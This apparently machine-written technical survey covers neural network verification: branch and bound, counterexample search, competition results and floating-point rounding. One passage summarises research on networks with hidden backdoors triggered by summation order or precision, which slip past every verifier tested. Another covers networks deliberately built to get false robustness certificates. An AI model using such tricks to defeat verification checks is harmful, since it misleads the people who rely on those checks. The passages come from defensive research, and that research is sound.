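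A tool can also carry information from one branch to another. If it proves that no violation occurs when neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, it can record this combination as a conflict and skip it in later branches. NeuralSAT borrows this technique from solvers for logical formulas. The same fact can serve as a cutting plane, an extra linear constraint that removes part of the over-approximation without removing any counterexample. With a₃ and a₇ as the 0-or-1 variables of the two neurons, the constraint is a₃ ≤ a₇. It tightens the relaxation even in branches that have not yet split on either neuron. α,β-CROWN infers such cutting planes from its own search.

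Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a related technique called Clip-and-Verify, which α,β-CROWN's developers added to their tool. It removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation and uses what remains to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. The developers report that it reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% on a set of problems about the stability of neural controllers. Neither competition report measures the separate effects of cutting planes or learned conflicts. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and solved 2,637 problems in 2026, but it combines conflict learning with several other methods. The 2026 judges also recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for it.

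### Shrinking the region where a violation could lie

When a proof fails, the over-approximation usually allows a violation in only part of the input region, and a tool can concentrate on that part. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this with linear programs.

Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two outputs:

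y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5)

The property is that y₂ − y₁ stays positive. This is true, and the smallest value is 0.5. The second neuron is always active. The first is unstable, with a range of [−2, 2] before the ReLU, so the relaxation allows y₁ to be as large as 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Hence

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5

which can be as low as −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The verifier DeepPoly computes this bound and cannot prove the property.

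Now assume that a violation exists, so that y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 at some input. The right-hand side above must then be at most zero there, which means x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Any violation therefore has x₁ in [−1, 0] and x₂ in [−1, −2/3], and the first neuron's value before the ReLU must lie in [−1/3, 1] instead of [−2, 2]. With the narrower range, the upper edge of the triangle drops to 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, and a second run of DeepPoly gives

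y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25 ≥ 0.25

So y₂ − y₁ would have to be positive at the supposed violation. This contradiction proves the property without splitting. The lower bound of 0.25 applies only to the part of the box where a violation was still possible.

The same reasoning works for difference bounds. In the running example, the sloped lower bound on f − f′ is 0.05x − 0.05. Suppose we want to show that f′ never exceeds f by 0.05 or more. A violation would require 0.05x − 0.05 ≤ −0.05, which means x ≤ 0. But for x ≤ 0 both neurons are inactive and the difference is zero, so no violation exists.

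Each round solves two linear programs for every input and every unstable neuron, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. The small example needs six. A digit image needs 1,568 for its pixels alone, and the tool repeats the process for each rival class. The method is not guaranteed to succeed, so Yang and colleagues stop it after a fixed number of rounds. It uses all the constraints that a violation would have to meet, whereas the loop by Elboher and colleagues refines a merged network around one spurious counterexample.

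### Searching for counterexamples

A verifier normally needs a concrete input to show that a query is satisfiable, because bounds alone can show a violation only when they place an entire region beyond the limit. Splitting can eventually produce such a region. In the running example, the difference on the piece [0.6, 1] lies in [0.06, 0.1], so every input in the piece is a violation for ε = 0.05. But testing a single input from that piece would have settled the query with much less work.

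The simplest search tries random points, as ReluDiff does. In the running example with ε = 0.05, violations fill a quarter of the region, so ten random points will almost certainly include one. With ε = 0.099, only points from 0.99 upwards violate the limit, and 100 random points miss all of them about 60% of the time. Random search becomes less effective as the number of network inputs grows. If a violation requires each of 20 inputs to be in the upper half of its range, a random point meets that condition about once in a million tries.

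A gradient attack is more targeted. It starts at some input, calculates which small change would increase the violation fastest, makes that change, and moves the input back to the nearest allowed value if it has left the region. In the running example, an attack that starts at any positive x reaches x = 1, where the difference is largest. If it starts at a negative x, both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero and the input doesn't change. Tools therefore restart the attack from many inputs.

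Gradient attacks find most violations in practice, but not all. α,β-CROWN's developers contributed SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some of which have counterexamples deliberately hidden from such attacks. SuperSimple found none of these counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, which suggests that combining a search with branch and bound helps when an attack alone fails.

The reverse mistake is to treat an unsuccessful search as a proof. SobolBox, a search-only tool, returns "unsatisfiable" when the outputs it has sampled are far from a violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 the judges recorded 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, far more than for any other tool.

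### Good provers that miss violations

Proving and searching use such different methods that a tool can be strong at one and weak at the other, as VeryDiff was on the digit networks. The 2026 competition has more extreme cases. Each total in the table is the highest number that any tool achieved on that set of problems.

| Problems | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | CORA | 45 of 45 | 0 of 17 |
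| ACAS Xu, "isomorphic" networks | PyRAT | 40 of 46 | 0 of 4 |
| ACAS Xu, "isomorphic" networks | Vibecheck | 34 of 46 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-100 images | NNV | 93 of 127 | 12 of 33 |
| CIFAR-100 images | n2v | 0 of 127 | 32 of 33 |

On the aircraft-parts problems, SobolBox found all 17 violations that CORA missed. CORA found all 47 violations on the standard ACAS Xu problems, so it is not weak at finding them in general. Ladner and colleagues do not explain why it missed the 17.

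The "isomorphic" problems are the closest in the competition to difference bounds. The organizers had not yet received a description of them, but the name suggests that they compare two networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN resolved all 50. PyRAT completed more proofs than Vibecheck but found none of the four violations, so a user of PyRAT alone would have seen "unknown" for pairs of networks that violate the property.

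### What the complexity results imply

Deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, as is deciding ε-equivalence. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, which here is a counterexample. A coNP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP.

A set of competition problems called SAT ReLU shows where the hardness comes from. Edoardo Manino built these networks from logical formulas, in which each variable is true (1) or false (0) and every clause must hold. One way to translate such a formula uses two kinds of terms:

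- The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. For values of 0 and 1, the term ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 in that case and 0 in all others.
- The term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so it penalizes values that are neither true nor false.

Let P be the sum of these terms over all clauses and variables. P is never negative, and it is zero only for an assignment that satisfies the formula. A network that computes ReLU(1 − P) therefore reaches 1 if the formula can be satisfied and stays below 1 if it cannot. With ε = 1, this network is ε-equivalent to one that always outputs zero exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method that settled every equivalence question could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal, no such method exists, however tight its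 bounds.

The hardness result describes how the worst cases grow as networks get larger. A particular pair of networks may still be easy to compare. For example, a single pass of ReluDiff proves that a network of any size equals its own copy. The problems from the hardness proof are also not necessarily the difficult ones in practice. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 of Manino's formulas, which have up to 100 variables, while many queries on ordinary image classifiers remained unresolved.

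A counterexample is always short, but unless NP = coNP, some true equivalences have no short proof. The competition's organizers would eventually like tools to supply a checkable proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer, and for some problems that proof could be very long.

### How many problems stay unresolved

Of the 3,373 problems in the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all but 209. It gave one wrong answer and left the other 208 unresolved. Five sets of image classifiers account for 190 of the 209:

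| Problems | Total | Not solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 |
| Fully connected classifiers, three datasets | 180 | 28 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 23 |
| Networks trained for provable robustness | 60 | 22 |
| The other 19 sets | 2,533 | 19 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

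Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. If correct, these proofs would settle the 77 problems that α,β-CROWN left open. However, ACT received penalties for 10 answers on other problems, and a false proof on the transformer problems would be hard to detect because their creators had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

These shares do not measure how often verification fails in everyday use. Several sets exclude problems that a quick analysis could solve, so the remaining ones are unusually hard. The time limits are also short, at 20 seconds for each sentence-classifier problem and just under two minutes for ACAS Xu.

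A larger test avoids both of these problems. It ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained for provable robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. These timeouts used roughly 35 days of computation.

Even a small share of unresolved cases can leave open which of two networks is more robust. Two of the six networks classify CIFAR-10 images and differ only in width. α,β-CROWN proved the narrower one correct and robust on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%. For the wider one, the figures were 60.3% and 14.3%. The true share could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower proven share.

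## Rounding errors in the verifier and in the deployed network

Interval arithmetic assumes exact calculations, but computers round almost every result. Neural networks often run in float32, a format that keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. A verifier is rigorous only if its bounds hold despite the rounding in its own calculations. Even then, its proof may not apply to the deployed network, because that network rounds too.

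*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) treats rounding errors in the verifier and in the deployed network as two separate problems. Because of rounding, the verifier may calculate bounds that don't hold for the exact network, which is the mathematical function that the stored weights define. The deployed program also rounds, so its outputs may differ from those of the exact network.

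### How rounding lowers an upper bound

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and a neuron adds three inputs, with x₁ in [0, 1] and both x₂ and x₃ in [0, 0.004]. The neuron's largest exact value is 1.008. Interval bound propagation adds the upper ends one at a time. The first sum, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, rounds to 1.00, and so does the second. The computed upper bound is therefore 1.00, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the neuron stays below 1.005.

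The same thing happens in float32 with larger numbers. The next float32 number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can produce false proofs. They found inputs for which a complete verifier's robustness claims were wrong, and built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found misclassified inputs within the certified distance of ordinary test inputs. Rounding in the certifier had made that distance slightly too large.

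### Outward rounding

The standard remedy is to round every lower end down and every upper end up. In the example, 1.004 becomes 1.01, and the next sum, 1.014, becomes 1.02. The resulting bound is sound and slightly higher than the true maximum of 1.008. The verifier must also round the limits of the input box outwards, because numbers such as 0.1 have no exact binary form.

In float32 or float64 (which keeps 53 binary digits), each rounding adds very little width but can take a lot of time. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Tsao and Talbot say PyRAT's rigorous mode is slow because the processor has to switch rounding direction so often. PyRAT also runs on graphics processors (GPUs), but the GPU version is not rigorous because it uses the PyTorch library, which gives no control over the rounding direction.

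A verifier can instead calculate with ordinary rounding and add an allowance for the error. In the usual model, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. This u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32 and 10⁻¹⁶ for float64. For a weighted sum of n terms, the total error is at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≈ nu

times the sum of the terms' absolute values, plus a minute amount for numbers very close to zero. This holds for any order of addition. Murray used such an allowance to bound how much each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier can stretch its input. The calculation took 19.5 seconds, while the same bounds in exact fractions had taken tens of hours.

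Allowances for rounding can also be far too large, partly because of the dependency problem. Das, Briggs and colleagues (2020) reduced this overestimate in *An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis* by keeping errors as formulas where possible. For a Fourier transform with 43,000 operations, they bounded the error by 7.8 × 10⁻¹³. The largest error in a million random trials was 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 126 times smaller, although random trials can miss the worst case.

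### Ball arithmetic

Ball arithmetic stores each number as a midpoint m and a radius ρ, which stand for the interval [m − ρ, m + ρ]. This is the centre-and-radius form of interval bound propagation, except that the radius also covers rounding. To add two balls, the computer adds their midpoints and their radii. To multiply them, it uses the midpoint m₁m₂ and the radius

|m₁|ρ₂ + |m₂|ρ₁ + ρ₁ρ₂

It then widens the result to cover rounding errors in the midpoint and radius. Multiplying 2 ± 0.1 by 3 ± 0.2 gives 6 ± 0.72, or [5.28, 6.72]. The exact range is [5.32, 6.72], so the ball extends 0.04 too far at the lower end.

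*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a network that decides which tasks get scarce resources, such as charging points for electric cars. Each owner reports how much their task is worth and, if it is accepted, pays the lowest value they could have reported and still been accepted. This removes the incentive to lie, but only if the system calculates the payment correctly.

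By design, the network's output never falls as the reported value rises, and an output of zero or more means acceptance. The system can therefore find the lowest accepted value by repeatedly halving an interval and checking the sign of the output at a point inside it. An output ball of [0.01, 0.03] proves acceptance and [−0.03, −0.01] proves rejection, while [−0.01, 0.02] proves neither. When the sign is unclear, the system starts again with 128 binary digits instead of 64, and then with 256 if needed. If the sign is still unclear, it reports an error.

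The search stops when the interval is at most 10⁻⁶ wide. The system then adds a small correction to the upper end so that a more demanding task never gets a lower price. On the main test problem, where tasks are worth 6 or 24, the price exceeds the exact threshold by at most about 0.00002. The final rounding accounts for at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of this excess.

Extra digits help here because the system evaluates the network at one input at a time, but they would not reduce an overestimate caused by the dependency problem. Dehghan and colleagues also avoid the deployment problem, unusually, by using the verified number itself to make decisions. Their system accepts a task if the task's reported value is at least the verified price.

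### The program that actually runs

Most verified networks run in separate software, which may use a different precision or add numbers in a different order. Suppose that a neuron computes

s = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact answer is 1. A float32 program that works from left to right gets 0, because rounding removes the 1 in the first addition. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1. A float64 program gets 1 in either order.

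Now suppose the network adds 10(1 − s) to the score of a wrong class. In exact arithmetic this term is zero, so a verifier that bounds the exact network can correctly prove that the term has no effect. On a machine that computes s as 0, the wrong class gains 10 points on every input.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, is about attacks of this kind. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which means bounding the exact output, from practical soundness, which means bounding the output that the deployed program produces. The first does not imply the second, even for a verifier with perfect outward rounding. To demonstrate this, they built networks with hidden backdoors that, as Murray describes them, are triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision, instead of a special input. All the verifiers they tested were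 vulnerable.

Outward rounding covers the deployed program if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations. In the example, a float32 verifier working from left to right would enclose 16,777,217 in [16,777,216, 16,777,218] and get [0, 2] for s, which includes both possible answers. But parallel hardware may add the numbers in an order unknown to the verifier, and that order may change from run to run. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness requires much more computation.

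Other software details can matter. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces the tiniest float32 numbers with zero, contrary to the default in the floating-point standard, and offers no supported way to turn this off. *TorchLean* (2026) also lists overflow, mixed precision and the choice of algorithm among the things that proofs about idealized networks leave out.

One response is to translate the network into ordinary program code and verify that. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems. With no added model of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but also reported 121 violations that did not exist.

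### False certificates for ordinary images

Murray measured the effect of rounding in the deployed network alone, using a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors. The certifier certifies an image if the margin is greater than L·r, where r is the largest allowed change to the image and L is an upper bound on how fast the margin can change.

Murray first looked for false certificates on three normally trained classifiers at their standard values of r, between 0.141 and 0.3. For each certified test image, Murray searched for another image within distance r that the float32 network classifies differently, but found none.

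Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output biases to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, the network barely changes. But float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses much of the detail in its hidden values before the cancellation. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, the search now found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. With similar changes, the search refuted 204 certificates for clothing images and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued).

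These results show that a network with good accuracy can still receive a false certificate from a formally verified certifier. They do not measure how often this happens in practice, because the networks were built to cause it and the search can miss violations.

### Allowing for the network's rounding

Murray's solution is essentially a layer-by-layer difference bound between the exact network and its floating-point version, with each layer adding its own rounding error. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. An image gets a certificate only if

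computed margin > L·r + e + e′

Here e bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image, and e′ bounds it everywhere in the region. The condition includes both because the computed margin already contains an error. If the margin is 0.50 and L·r is 0.48, the exact-arithmetic test succeeds. With e = e′ = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.52, so the image stays unresolved.

The table shows the share of test inputs certified for float32 networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset. For the last column, Murray tightened the allowance by also running the network in float64 and measuring how far the results differed.

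| Network | Rounding ignored | With rounding allowance | With measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss of certificates on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from large inputs combined with a small r. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while L·r depends only on the size of the change. On average, the rounding allowance was slightly larger than L·r. Since measurement recovered about half of the lost certificates, much of the allowance must have been an overestimate.

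In float64, the method lost no certificates when it allowed for rounding. In float16, which keeps only 11 binary digits, it certified nothing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. For a sum of that many terms in float16, the number of terms n times the unit roundoff u is 1.5, so the rounding allowance exceeds the sum of the terms' absolute values.

Murray also tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs, on five image classifiers. Even with a deliberately lenient allowance for float32 rounding, it kept between 1.3% and 70% of its verified accuracy on four of them, and 99.6% on the fifth. GPUPoly adds an error term for rounding at every product in its analysis, and these terms accumulate through the layers.

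### Continuous constraint solvers

Tsao and Talbot instead propose basing rigorous verification on continuous constraint solvers. These solvers search for real numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities, and they have used outward rounding for decades. Their solver, JET, represents every neuron as a variable with an interval and every step of the network as a constraint. It also adds the negation of the property as a constraint, so any solution is a counterexample.

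JET narrows the intervals in both directions. For example, given x = y + z, it can bound x using y + z and y using x − z. A condition on the output can therefore rule out some of the inputs. When the intervals stop shrinking, JET splits the input region into boxes, as in branch and bound, and tests the midpoint of each box. If some boxes shrink to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a decision, the result is "unknown".

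Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine of the SAT ReLU problems, which encode logical formulas. They gave each tool five minutes per problem and switched off all preliminary counterexample searches.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, processor, outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
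| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs. On one problem, α,β-CROWN gave a false proof on the CPU and "unknown" on the GPU. This difference suggests a numerical cause, but Tsao and Talbot do not trace the errors to particular rounding steps. With its competition settings, α,β-CROWN had solved every problem in this set correctly.

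The experiment provides little evidence about JET's main advantage, because JET completed no proofs and both of its answers were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. Intervals also reintroduce the dependency problem, and Tsao and Talbot plan to replace them with a representation that tracks how neurons depend on each other.

They also question the mixed-integer solvers that many verifiers use for exact answers. On a system of trigonometric equations, the solver Gurobi returned values that differed from the guaranteed intervals of a constraint solver by up to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error this small would rarely change a verdict, and the equations have little in common with a ReLU network.

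### When rounding decides the verdict

Rounding error is usually negligible compared with the overestimate from interval arithmetic. In float32, a sum of 1,024 terms has an error of at most about 0.006% of the terms' total absolute value, while interval arithmetic made the range of 2.1x − 2x 41 times as wide as the true range. If such a loose bound is still enough to prove a property, the true output is probably too far from the limit for a small rounding error to push it past.

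This is not guaranteed, however. When Murray allowed r to be as small as necessary, a search found 30 false certificates for each of the three normally trained classifiers in each format:

| Format | Range of r for the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The certified images lie extremely close to a boundary between two classes, so their margins are close to zero. Because r is so small, L·r is tiny and leaves almost no room for rounding error. The same risk exists for exact verifiers at any r, because they can certify a region whose worst margin is barely positive. A tighter bound allows more proofs but removes slack that might have absorbed a rounding error.

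Difference bounds have this problem when ε is very small. The methods that Murray cites for comparing a network with its pruned or quantized version assume that both run in exact arithmetic. If the exact outputs differ by at most τ, and rounding changes them by at most ρ and ρ′, the deployed outputs can differ by as much as

τ + ρ + ρ′

Two identical copies of a network, for which τ is zero, may give different outputs on different hardware. ReluDiff's proof that they are equivalent applies to the deployed programs only when ε is greater than ρ + ρ′.
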